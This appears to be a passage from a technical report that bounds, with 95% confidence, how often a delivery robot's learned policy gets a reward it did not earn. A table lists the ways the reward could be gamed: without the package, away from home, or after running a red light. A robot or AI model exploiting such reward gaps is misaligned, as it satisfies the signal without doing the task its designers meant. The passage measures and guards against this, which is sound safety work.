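At most 1.1% of this policy's episodes give the robot a reward it did not earn, a claim about the world that depends on tests. The 1.1% is the sum of the three limits in the table, which hold jointly with 95% confidence. Each row comes from a separate random sample of episodes, and no sample contained a failure.

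| Assumption | Evidence | Limit on failures | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a label first reports g, the robot has collected the package | 2,000 episodes, compared with the depot's records | 0.2% of episodes | The robot can earn the reward without the package |
| When the machine pays, the robot is at home | 2,000 episodes, compared with position beacons | 0.2% | The robot can earn the reward elsewhere |
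| If the robot has run a red light, a label reports v before the machine would pay, or at the same step | 600 episodes, which people watched in full on roadside cameras | 0.7% | The robot can earn the reward after a violation |

The statement has these limits:

- It does not say how often the robot misses a reward that it has earned.
- It does not cover red lights that the robot runs after the delivery.
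- The 600 episodes included only four junctions that the robot entered in reverse, too few to estimate how often the classifier misses violations there.
- Further training, a new classifier, or use at night or in rain cancels the 1.1% limit until someone repeats the tests. The two claims about labels remain valid.
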